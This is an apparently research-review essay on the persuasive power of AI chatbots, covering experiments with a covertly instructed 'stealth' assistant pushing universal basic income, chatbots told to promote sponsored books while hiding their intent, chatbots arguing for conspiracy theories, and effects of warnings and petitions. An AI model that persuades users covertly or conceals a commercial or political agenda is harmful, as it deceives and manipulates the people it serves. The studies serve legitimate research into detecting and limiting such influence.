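Users trusted the stealth assistant as much as the unmodified one and sent it about as many messages. But the researchers were paying them to stay, as a company usually would not, so the number of messages is weak evidence of whether they would otherwise have left. Measured in standard deviations, users' willingness to keep using the stealth assistant fell by about three times as much as their opinions changed. That seems too large a loss for a business to accept, though perhaps not for a government that had taken control of an assistant.

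Arguing harder for UBI would probably have annoyed people more. Velez and colleagues took 437 messages where the assistant's reply had mentioned UBI and generated a second reply to each using the overt instruction. They scored both replies with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. The original, stealth replies scored 0.41 SD higher overall, and 0.76 SD higher in the cases where the overt reply also mentioned UBI.

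The researchers conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect, and that open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They tested one hidden instruction at one level of restraint, and a chatbot could do more than make a passing remark without arguing openly. A company might also train a model to persuade, as researchers did in the British study, or have it draw on biased sources. The model could lean slightly left or right on every subject, which would give it many more chances to persuade, although Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders would also have more chances to detect the bias.

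Other features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid participants to use the assistant regularly, redesigned the product to create openings for persuasion, and chose an issue on which opinions should change easily. They expect a smaller effect on a more partisan subject. But persuasion may also have been harder in some ways, because participants had used the assistant for only four weeks when it began, and the consent form had warned them that they might see persuasive information. Some people have used the same chatbot for years without such a warning.

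A bigger limitation is that the assistant mostly raised UBI with people who had asked about something else, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who go to a chatbot with a political question.

### How often people raise politics themselves

Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, about six weeks before the midterm elections. According to its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), 5.75 per cent of these conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent, or around 25 conversations, users asked whom or what to vote for. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes the 0.01 per cent figure as the upper end of Anthropic's confidence interval.

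*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found a similar pattern earlier in the year, in Anthropic's usage data for April and May. Politics was the main subject of about half a per cent of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Nearly half of these political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3 per cent ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primaries in May, the political share rose by about 20 per cent compared with states that voted later.

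*Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 10 per cent of American conversations on Claude touched on politics on Election Day. More than 5 per cent were about elections or voting, ten times the share in September, so the September figures were a poor guide to November. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. In judicial races and ballot measures, however, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote.

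This timing matters to anyone who might misuse an assistant, because a biased answer on the day of the vote reaches people who are about to act, before its effect can fade. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of arguments spread over eight weeks, most of which had time to fade. Some of the people asking on Election Day had presumably voted already or only wanted directions to a polling station, so the number who could still change their minds was smaller than the total who asked.

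The share of conversations about politics can also understate how many people use a chatbot for politics, because one person can have many conversations. On Velez and colleagues' platform, only 0.74 per cent of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterms, but that was 1,501 conversations among 3,160 participants, or nearly one for every two people. Although some participants must have had several of these conversations and many had none, the share who ever raised the subject was surely well above 0.74 per cent.

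*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey report published in October, reported that 8 per cent of American adults were using chatbots for election information, mostly to learn about candidates or issues. About half of adults use chatbots at all, so this is roughly one user in six. The 8 per cent figure is also about nine times the rate at which Wisconsin voters replied to a campaign's AI texts, and nobody had to pay to recruit these users.

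If all of these people used the same assistant, and it argued for one candidate and won over 2 per cent of them, the candidate would gain 0.08 × 2, or 0.16 percentage points, among all adults. If it won over 10 per cent, the gain would be 0.8 points, enough to decide a close race. In practice, these people use assistants from several companies, and one that openly favoured a candidate would soon make the news. The hypothetical figures still give a better sense of scale than the 0.01 per cent of conversations, because an assistant could also try to persuade people who ask only where the candidates stand.

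### Who asks, and about what

Velez and colleagues doubt that people who bring up politics with a chatbot would be easy to persuade. These people are probably the most politically engaged, and engaged people tend to have the firmest views. This argument follows Zaller's account of who resists a message, but it assumes a person's views are equally firm on every subject. For example, someone who has followed the Senate race for a year may know nothing about the candidates for county judge.

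NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a report on the midterms, describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates allied with Donald Trump's Make America Great Again movement, and asked which candidates fitted his values. ChatGPT replied that it should not tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots to research minor races with little news coverage, compare candidates for governor or check viral claims.

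The UBI experiment left out users like Johnson, who chose the topic himself, gave the assistant his full attention and wanted its help to reach a decision. He also knew its weakness, calling ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select facts that push people further in the direction they were already leaning, leaving them more confident without having learned much. That kind of influence would strengthen existing opinions, whereas the experiments measure how far a chatbot can reverse them.

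Some chatbots were less careful than Johnson's. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported on the eve of the election that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. Such reports show that these conversations happen, but they can't establish how common they are or whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

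### When the user asks for a recommendation

Shopping is a cleaner test of what happens when users raise the subject themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book they would receive after the study from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot powered by one of five leading models, and the researchers varied how it treated the sponsored books.

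Anyone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table gives the share of these guesses that were right, with people who noticed no bias counted as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
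|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chatbots' influence came from conversation, while a book's position in the list made little difference. The five models did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. Even when the chatbot hid its intent, people took a sponsored book twice as often as chance would predict. Hiding its intent halved its advantage over chance, from about 41 percentage points to about 21. The assistant in the UBI experiment also had to be discreet, but discretion in the book experiment came nowhere near reducing the chatbot's influence to a tenth.

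The main reason for the difference is that a shopper who asks for a book has already raised the subject on which the seller wants to influence them. The chatbot can recommend a book without changing the topic, because a recommendation is what the user came for. As a result, nearly every shopper is exposed to the attempt at persuasion, whereas the stealth assistant's first difficulty was getting that exposure.

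The shopping chatbot's suggestions were also easier to accept. The assistant in the UBI experiment argued against what each person already thought, whereas few shoppers already object to a particular novel. The chatbot also controlled which books people saw, which an assistant discussing a well-known policy can't do. Taking the chatbot's advice cost nothing. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar in place of the book, between 61 and 70 per cent of people in every condition took the dollar, so most were not very attached to their choice. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which titles had been sponsored, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

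This experiment also has problems of external validity, because the researchers recruited people to shop, and someone spending their own money might compare prices or read reviews first. The 61 per cent figure is a share of choices, so it can't be compared with a 0.36 SD shift in opinion. But the basic situation carries over to everyday use. People often ask assistants for recommendations about products, doctors and places to live, and on all of these a company with something to sell could influence them without changing the subject.

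A voter who asks a chatbot whether to support a party's Senate candidate usually favors a party already and will notice an answer that contradicts that preference. But a voter who photographs a ballot and asks which of two unfamiliar judges to choose is much like the book shopper, with no prior view and a decision to make. How far that voter would follow a biased answer depends on how much more influence a chatbot has over people who know little about the subject.

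## Whether results depend on people knowing little about the topic

A voter choosing between two unfamiliar judges knows little that could counter a chatbot's account of them. Participants in persuasion experiments may often know just as little about the topic they are given. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute chatbots' influence mainly to the number of facts they supply. If that is right, chatbots should be most persuasive to people who know little about a topic and have no settled view of it. Experiments on obscure topics would then overestimate how much chatbots change people's views on familiar ones, such as abortion or a presidential race.

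### What it means to be familiar with a subject

Familiarity with a topic can mean four things. Factual knowledge is how much a person would get right in a quiz on the subject. Political interest is how closely they follow politics in general. Strength of opinion is how firmly they hold a view, whether or not they know much about it. Pretreatment is how much public argument about the topic they had encountered before the experiment.

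Knowing little about a topic and having weak opinions on it often go together, but a tenant may be passionate about rent control without having read any research on it. A chatbot with plenty of evidence should persuade this tenant easily if lack of knowledge makes people persuadable, but should have difficulty if weak opinions do.

An argument can look weaker than it is if participants heard it before the experiment, a problem called pretreatment that the political scientists James Druckman and Thomas Leeper examined in a 2012 article on communication experiments. Suppose that an argument moves people from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale the first time they hear it and has no effect after that. If 80 per cent of participants have already heard it, the sample starts at an average of 58, and the experiment finds an effect of only 2 points. The argument had already moved the sample by 8 points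 on average, so the small effect doesn't show that these people are hard to persuade. But 2 points is the right prediction for a campaign that repeats the argument to the same public.

People's existing knowledge of a topic may limit a chatbot less than it limits a campaign, because a chatbot can look for arguments that a particular person hasn't heard. For example, Americans have argued about the minimum wage for decades, but few could say what happened to jobs in a city that raised it.

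People may also have absorbed opinions about AI before an experiment begins. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of warning some participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. Among people who saw no warning, Republicans were already more likely than Democrats to believe this, perhaps because of earlier complaints about "woke AI". The stronger of two warnings reduced persuasion somewhat more among Democrats, to whom the idea was presumably newer, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40).

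### Why the least informed may not change most

If Zaller is right that people who know little about politics receive fewer messages but accept a larger share of those they receive, people with a moderate amount of knowledge may change their views most, because they are informed enough to come across a message but not enough to resist it. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a public divided into three equal groups.

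| Political knowledge | Receive the message | Accept it if they receive it | Change their minds in everyday life | Change their minds in a paid experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The least informed people appear five times as persuadable as the best informed in the paid experiment because it delivers the message to everyone, even though they change their views least in everyday life.

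Someone who used the experiment to predict the total effect would also overestimate it. In the experiment, 30 per cent of participants change their minds, and on average half the public receives the message, so the prediction would be that 15 per cent of the public will change. The true figure is just under 10 per cent, because the people who receive the message are mostly those who resist it. Knowing the exact size of the audience doesn't prevent this error. Forecasts about chatbots will have the same error if Velez and colleagues are right that the most engaged people are the most likely to discuss politics with one.

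These numbers are based on the assumption that acceptance falls steeply as knowledge rises. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers dispute whether groups differ much in how they respond to the same message. If informed and uninformed people respond alike, who takes part in an experiment matters much less.

### Effects on familiar subjects

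Chatbots have changed people's opinions on some of the best-known subjects in American politics. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, these subjects included the minimum wage and immigration.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, chose the war in Ukraine and immigration partly because people were already thinking about them. In the Ukraine experiment, 811 Americans talked for up to six minutes with one of two chatbots. One was neutral, and the other argued for keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. Walter excluded everyone who started at the midpoint, so all participants already wanted either more or less aid. The persuasive chatbot brought them 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the neutral one did (standard error 0.07). Most participants still gave the same answer as before, and moving to a compromise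 is easier than joining the other side.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller effects. About 3,700 Americans read a message from GPT-4 or exchanged six turns with it, on either immigration or politics in the classroom. In most conditions, the model moved average opinion by 2.5 to 4 per cent of the scale. Chen and colleagues' 20-point effect also concerned immigration, so these smaller effects don't show that opinions on divisive, familiar subjects are hard to change. Some of the gap between the studies arises because GPT-4 is an older model, and because one result is a change in average opinion while the other is a change in the share of supporters.

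Argyle and colleagues also asked broader questions, such as how many immigrants the country should admit, while Chen and colleagues asked about college fees for one group of immigrants. Someone who has heard about immigration for years may never have considered those fees.

The same is true of the British study's 707 issues. Hackenburg and colleagues took many of their topics from the polling company YouGov and removed those that had little to do with current British politics. For the rest, they chose 15 areas central to political debate, such as healthcare and immigration, and had GPT-4o write specific positions within each. Participants surely knew of the National Health Service but may not have heard of the particular reform the chatbot defended.

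How much the choice of issue matters is clearer from an earlier experiment with static messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, measured the opinions of 25,982 Americans on ten issues, after most of them had read a short message by a researcher or one of 24 models. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The standard deviation of this effect across issues was 2.3 points, compared with 1.0 across models of the same size. If other issues vary in the same way, about 95 per cent of them should have an effect within this range:

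*5.8 ± 1.96 × 2.3 ≈ 1 to 10 points*

The range is rough because it comes from only ten issues. The researchers also chose issues on which an earlier study had changed opinions, so a random selection of political issues would probably include more effects near zero.

Differences in what people already know may explain part of this variation. In a 2023 article on the 2020 presidential election, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that messages about Joe Biden moved voters more than messages about Donald Trump. Voters knew less about Biden, so messages about him were more likely to tell them something new. If this explanation is right, campaigns often have small effects partly because voters already have the information, not only because loyal partisans refuse to listen. But Biden and Trump differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of knowledge.

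Velez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that found a similar contrast between two policies. Persuasive messages changed opinion on universal basic income whether or not the researchers had selected them for their effectiveness, but clearly changed opinion on an immigration policy only when the researchers matched them to particular kinds of people.

### Comparing participants within an experiment

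The most direct test would compare informed and uninformed people who talked to the same chatbot about the same issue. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about political knowledge in both studies, but the main papers don't report how the persuasive effect varied with knowledge. Velez and colleagues asked about political interest but report no test of factual knowledge. Most published comparisons instead divide people by their initial opinion.

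DiGiuseppe and Robison selected people with a particular gap in their knowledge, recruiting Americans who believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits make a country poorer. Of the 2,414 people they screened, 93 per cent held at least one of six such beliefs. Among participants who had seen no warning about bias, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4 after three exchanges with ChatGPT, and 34 per cent gave it up completely.

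These results fit the idea that people are easy to persuade when they lack accurate information, but they come from comparing answers before and after a conversation, without a control group that had no conversation. Everyone began with at least moderate agreement, so some people would have given a lower answer the second time anyway. Participants' self-reported knowledge of the topic made no detectable difference to the effect of the bias warnings, but that doesn't tell us whether better-informed people were harder to persuade.

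The UBI experiment provides the best estimates of how persuasion varies with strength of opinion. Velez and colleagues measured how far each person's initial view was from the midpoint of a five-point scale. For each point of distance, the effect of the openly persuasive conversation was 0.078 SD smaller (standard error 0.039). A person at either end of the scale would therefore have moved about 0.16 SD less than a neutral person, a substantial difference given the average effect of 0.36 SD. The pattern was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded neutral participants (p = 0.15).

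The stealth assistant's effect did not detectably depend on the strength of people's views. The effect was an estimated 0.007 SD smaller for each point of distance (standard error 0.027), which is compatible with anything from 0.06 SD smaller to 0.05 SD larger. Since the average stealth effect was only 0.034 SD, this experiment could not have ruled out an effect that disappears among people with strong views.

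Distance from the midpoint is also an imperfect measure of conviction, because people sometimes choose "strongly agree" on a policy they first heard of that morning. Starting position limits how far people can move. Someone who starts at 20 on a 100-point scale can move 80 points towards full agreement, while someone who starts at 90 can move only 10. In the British study, the average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot. Opponents may have moved further because they had more room to, so the larger effect doesn't mean that they were more open-minded.

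Other experiments also give little sign that people who initially disagree can't be persuaded. Chen and colleagues' 2025 comparison of chatbots and campaign videos found similar effects in the full sample and among people who had opposed the advocated position. In Walter's Ukraine experiment, people at both extremes were about equally likely to move far towards the middle. Argyle and colleagues divided participants by initial opinion and mostly found no significant differences between types of message within each group, but some groups had only about 50 people per condition.

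In Walter's study, people with higher degrees moderated their views slightly more. If education reflects knowledge, the hypothesis predicts the opposite. But the analysis combined people who had talked to the persuasive and neutral chatbots and didn't test whether the difference between the chatbots' effects varied with education, so it can't show whom the persuasive chatbot influenced most. Walter also found that people who changed their opinions tended to report learning something new. That fits the hypothesis, although people may say they learned something to explain why they changed their minds.

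Researchers could test the role of prior information by randomising it. They could send half the participants a summary of the main facts and arguments on both sides a week before the experiment, then assign people from both halves to a persuasive chatbot or a control conversation. If the chatbot works mainly by filling gaps in people's knowledge, it should have less effect on those who received the summary. The study would have to be large, because detecting a difference in the chatbot's effect between the two halves takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. As an easier first step, Hackenburg and colleagues could compare the effects on better- and worse-informed participants in the data they already have.

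### What reweighting can repair

Paid participants can be more politically engaged than the average voter. Among the people whom Velez and colleagues randomised, 83 per cent had voted in 2024, compared with 72 per cent of registered voters in the same three states. For the 2022 midterms, the figures were 61 and 48 per cent. One open conversation still had a large effect on this group, so large effects don't depend on participants ignoring politics, at least on a subject as little debated as UBI.

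The sample was also 52 per cent Democratic and 16 per cent Republican, compared with 39 and 31 per cent of registered voters. This imbalance can make an estimate too high or too low, because neither the left nor the right is always easier to persuade. When a chatbot openly argued against people's views on UBI, supporters moved more than opponents. Chen and colleagues found the reverse on immigration and the minimum wage, where Claude changed the positions of 26 per cent of people who had opposed the more liberal policy and 12 per cent of those who had supported it.

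Argyle and colleagues used quotas to roughly match their sample to the American census on age, gender and ethnicity, but this does not guarantee that it matches the public on knowledge or interest.

Reweighting adjusts the results afterwards, by giving more weight to kinds of people who are rarer in the sample than in the population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation moves well-informed people by 4 points and poorly informed people by 12. In a sample that is 70 per cent well informed, the average effect is:

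*0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.4 points*

If only 40 per cent of the public is well informed, reweighting the sample to match gives:

*0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.8 points*

This works only if the researchers measured how much participants knew about the topic. Weighting by age and gender would leave the estimate near 6.4 unless they were closely related to that knowledge.

Chen and colleagues adjusted the effect of their minimum wage video by reweighting the earlier study's participants to resemble the new ones on ten characteristics. The effect fell from 9.7 points to 5.9, although both samples came from Prolific and differed only slightly on each characteristic. If the adjustment is right, such small differences can change a result by two-fifths. But the standard error also halved, from 1.6 to 0.8 points. Reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise, so something else in the calculation may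 have changed too.

Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as a willingness to read 600 words from a chatbot, or represent people who would never join a survey site. It also can't remove the effects of pretreatment that everyone in the sample shares. Every adult in a 2025 experiment on the minimum wage had lived through years of argument about it, so weighting their answers couldn't show how people would respond if the subject were new.

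### Predicting from one topic, office or country to another

If a chatbot can change opinions on an obscure issue, it can probably change them on a famous one too, since experiments have found effects on both. But the size of the effect on one is a poor guide to the size on the other. Results from Google DeepMind's invented products need particular caution because nobody can have heard arguments about them before. Estimated effects range from 1 to 10 points across issues, which suggests that evaluators should test several subjects, including some that people have argued about for years, and report how much the results vary.

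How much a chatbot changes people's views on a policy doesn't reliably predict how much it changes their views on a candidate. Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect on the Massachusetts drug measure than on the Harris–Trump race. Part of the reason may be that voters can learn most of what they want to know about a presidential candidate from the party label. The label helps them much less in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party, or in a judicial election without party labels. A policy experiment may be a better guide to those races than an experiment on Harris and Trump, but Lin and colleagues tested only candidates for national office.

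The assumption that an effect will be the same size in another country has the least support. The effects in Canada and Poland may have been larger than in the United States because Americans already knew a great deal about Trump, but the countries also differ in their parties, news media and electoral systems. Reweighting a British sample to match the ages and education of Brazilians would not correct for the participants' lack of experience with Brazilian politics, so a developer would need to test a model on Brazilians to estimate how much it could influence Brazilian voters.

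## Whether the effects last, change behaviour and survive warnings and opposing messages

Even if a developer tests a model on the right voters and the right subject, the test mostly measures what people think a few minutes after the conversation ends. An election may be weeks away, which gives people time to forget the chatbot's arguments and hear others. And a changed opinion affects the result only if it changes what people do.

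### What remains after a month

Several teams have put the same questions to their participants again after a delay.

| Experiment | Subject | Delay | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | Harris or Trump | Over a month | 26%, not distinguishable from zero |

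On policy questions, between a third and three-fifths of the effect seems to last about a month, but in the debating study most of the AI's effect had gone after five to ten months. A conversation with a chatbot doesn't seem to have a more lasting effect than other media. The three-minute film that Chen and colleagues tested kept 56 per cent of its effect, almost exactly the same share as the chatbot.

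Dropout makes these figures less certain. Only 3,412 of Chen and colleagues' 5,198 participants, or 66 per cent, answered the second survey. If everyone who left had gone back to their old opinion, the share remaining would be:

*0.567 × 0.656 ≈ 0.37*

That assumption is pessimistic, since people ignore survey invitations for many reasons unrelated to immigration. The true figure for this experiment is probably between 37 and 57 per cent.

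In the election study, Lin and colleagues report that about a third of the change in candidate preference persisted, or a quarter if the 16 per cent who did not return had reverted completely. Vargiu and Nai took the one-third figure as an answer to critics who expected the shifts to be short-lived. But the figure comes from checking whether the people who had moved furthest during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point a month later, rather than from comparing the people who talked to the two chatbots.

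This pattern can appear without any persuasion. Suppose someone's real view stays at 50, but they carelessly answer 45 before the conversation, then 50 after it and 50 again a month later. The analysis would count this as a five-point change that lasted in full. Lin and colleagues defended the method with simulations, but they simulated first answers without this kind of error.

Comparing the two randomised groups avoids the problem and gives the 26 per cent in the table. The results for vote choice were erratic. A month later, the gap in Harris's share between the two groups was 3.0 percentage points, about the same as straight after the conversation, while the gap in Trump's share had fallen from 2.2 points to almost nothing. The researchers point out that a shrunken effect in a smaller sample is hard to detect, so the experiment doesn't show that the effect disappeared, and it provides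 little evidence about how long a chatbot's influence on a presidential vote lasts.

### The exception of conspiracy beliefs

The best-known evidence that a chatbot can have a lasting effect on people's beliefs predates these studies. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each account into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants then had a three-round conversation, lasting about eight minutes, with a chatbot that tried to refute the evidence they had given. The others discussed an unrelated subject.

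In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. About 27 per cent of treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of controls. The researchers asked again after ten days and after two months, and found no detectable change in belief. The estimated change over two months was 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3. Even if the 14 per cent who dropped out had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

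These figures come from the original paper, to which *Science* has since attached an expression of concern. The published analysis did not apply the screening criteria consistently with the paper's description, according to Phelan's summary for the journal's publisher, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers found the inconsistencies themselves. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, and the main analyses now include 2,044 believers, down from 2,190 in the original abstract. The two main results, a reduction of about 20 per cent and its persistence for two months, still hold.

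Later experiments have repeated the immediate effect many times. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbot conversations reduced belief in fraud at the 2020 election among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed such claims, and that the firmest believers moved most. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found the effect again in two experiments with 2,193 people. The effect persisted when the researchers halved the length of the chatbot's replies or replaced the conversation with one tailored message, and shrank substantially only when they told the chatbot to argue without facts. The researchers measured belief immediately after the exchange, so their results support the size of the effect but not its durability. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a lasting reduction, which is some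 further support for durability.

It isn't clear why conspiracy beliefs stay changed when opinions on policy drift back. One possibility is that the chatbot answers the reasons the believer has just given. A believer who learns that a piece of evidence was false has lost a reason for the belief, whereas someone who hears five good arguments for a tax still has all their old reasons for opposing it, and will find them persuasive again once the new arguments fade from memory. If so, the two-month result is a poor guide to political persuasion, and forecasts are better based on the month-long figures in the table. Losing one false belief also doesn't make people better judges of the next claim, according to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, a 2025 paper on the same kind of conversation.

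### From opinions to actions

Fading matters less if a chatbot can get people to act during the conversation, because a signature or donation remains even if they later change their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether a chatbot can do this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, who gave 17,950 responses because some took part more than once. Participants talked to an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment groups, the model tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear weapons, the voting system or the treatment of pigs. The control group chatted about something neutral, such as recycling.

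People who then said they wanted to sign counted as signing only if they opened the petition, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and submitted the form. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second.

Both experiments also measured support for the petition on a seven-point scale. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not also produce the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18.

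Correlations across so few conditions are imprecise. With 15 conditions, a result of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is wider. The results for one strategy are more convincing. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue, which did best in the British study of 2025, again ranked among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it was the worst of the eight at producing signatures. Its effect on signatures was 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies and 21.2 for one that had people plan when and how they would act.

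The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions moved mainly among participants who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the American election experiment. Each chatbot made its own candidate's supporters say they were more likely to vote, by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but had no detectable effect on the other side's turnout intentions. In Canada, the same comparison showed no significant effect on turnout intentions.

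This creates two problems for anyone testing a model. An evaluator who used opinion ratings to find the strongest prompt would probably choose the factual one, and would then underestimate by about a third how many signatures the model could obtain. A test that measures only changes in opinion will also miss people who already agreed but needed persuading to act, and a campaign may care more about them than about its opponents. The conversations increased both support and signing on average, so an attitude test can show that a model has some influence, but it is much less reliable for ranking models or prompts by their effect on behaviour.

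*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also found different effects on beliefs and actions. Chatbots could both raise and lower people's belief in a conspiracy theory. But the chatbots that argued against the theory had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote afterwards, while those that argued for it had little effect.

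The actions in the petition experiments took little effort or money. Signing meant typing a little and perhaps getting some emails, and the donations came out of a bonus that the researchers had just promised. Hackenburg and colleagues call the behaviours "relatively low-cost". In the first experiment, people could also click a button up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation, at 3 pence a click. This was the most tedious task, and the chatbot added only 2.3 clicks, a result that was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty. Going to a polling station three weeks later is harder than any of these tasks, and people have to remember to do it without a chatbot prompting them. The 19.7-point effect is therefore better evidence about online petitions, small donations and newsletter sign-ups than about voting.

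### What warnings do

People who suspect that a chatbot has an agenda can discount what it tells them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short paragraph before a political conversation, warning them that language models can sound confident when wrong, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval, 37 to 60). Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect. General trust in AI did not fall significantly.

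The size of the reduction depends on how one combines the experiments. The warning lowered the average shift by 2.06 points, and the average shift without a warning was 8.42, which suggests a reduction of only about a quarter. This may understate the effect on persuasion, because part of the shift was probably ordinary drift towards the middle, which a warning can't prevent. The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and there was no group without a persuasive conversation to measure the drift. If people would have drifted by two points anyway, a warning that cut the total shift from eight points to four would have removed four of the six points due to persuasion, or two-thirds.

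An accusation of partisan bias has a similar effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested two such warnings on people who held a mistaken belief about economics. The lighter one said that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the other party. The stronger one added details about the politics of OpenAI's Sam Altman and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The lighter warning reduced the change in belief by 23 per cent and the stronger one by 28 per cent. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 34 per cent abandoned it without a warning, compared with 22 per cent with the stronger one. The transcripts suggest that these participants stayed engaged, since they wrote more and argued back more.

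Other kinds of disclosure seem to reduce persuasion very little. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, policy messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, and it made no significant difference whether readers thought an AI or a person had written them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told one group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to another group as a debate. Neither noticeably weakened the effect on conspiracy beliefs.

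The warnings that worked gave people a reason to doubt the content. Readers who are told that the facts may be one-sided can look for what is missing, but knowing that a message was written by an AI or is meant to persuade doesn't show whether its facts are sound. The subject may matter too, since Orchinik and Rand caution that their result on political attitudes may not apply to factual beliefs. Part of the contrast could also be due to chance. Costello and colleagues had about 130 people in each of these two groups, enough to detect a halving of the effect but not the reduction of roughly a quarter that DiGiuseppe and Robison found.

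A public that has learned to distrust political chatbots would probably be harder to persuade than most experiments suggest, though far from immune. It is difficult to say how much harder, because participants in these studies read the warning moments before the conversation. Nobody knows whether users would still have a public information campaign in mind when they talked to a chatbot months later. Distrust can also lead people to reject accurate information. The chatbot in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment had instructions to be truthful and was correcting errors, so the people who resisted it were more likely to stay wrong.

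### Hearing the other side

In politics, people who hear the case for a policy often hear the case against it too. Very few chatbot experiments include both. The debating study describes persuasion as a contest between rival parties, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well each persuader did without an opponent.

In the most relevant experiments, by Costello and colleagues, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. Chatbots that argued for the theory substantially increased belief in it, and later corrections reversed the increase. So a correction can still work after a persuasive conversation, at least when it is accurate and comes soon. But participants received the correction as part of the study. They might not have looked for one themselves, because those who had talked to the misleading chatbot rated it as more informative than others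 rated the debunking chatbot, and reported more trust in AI.

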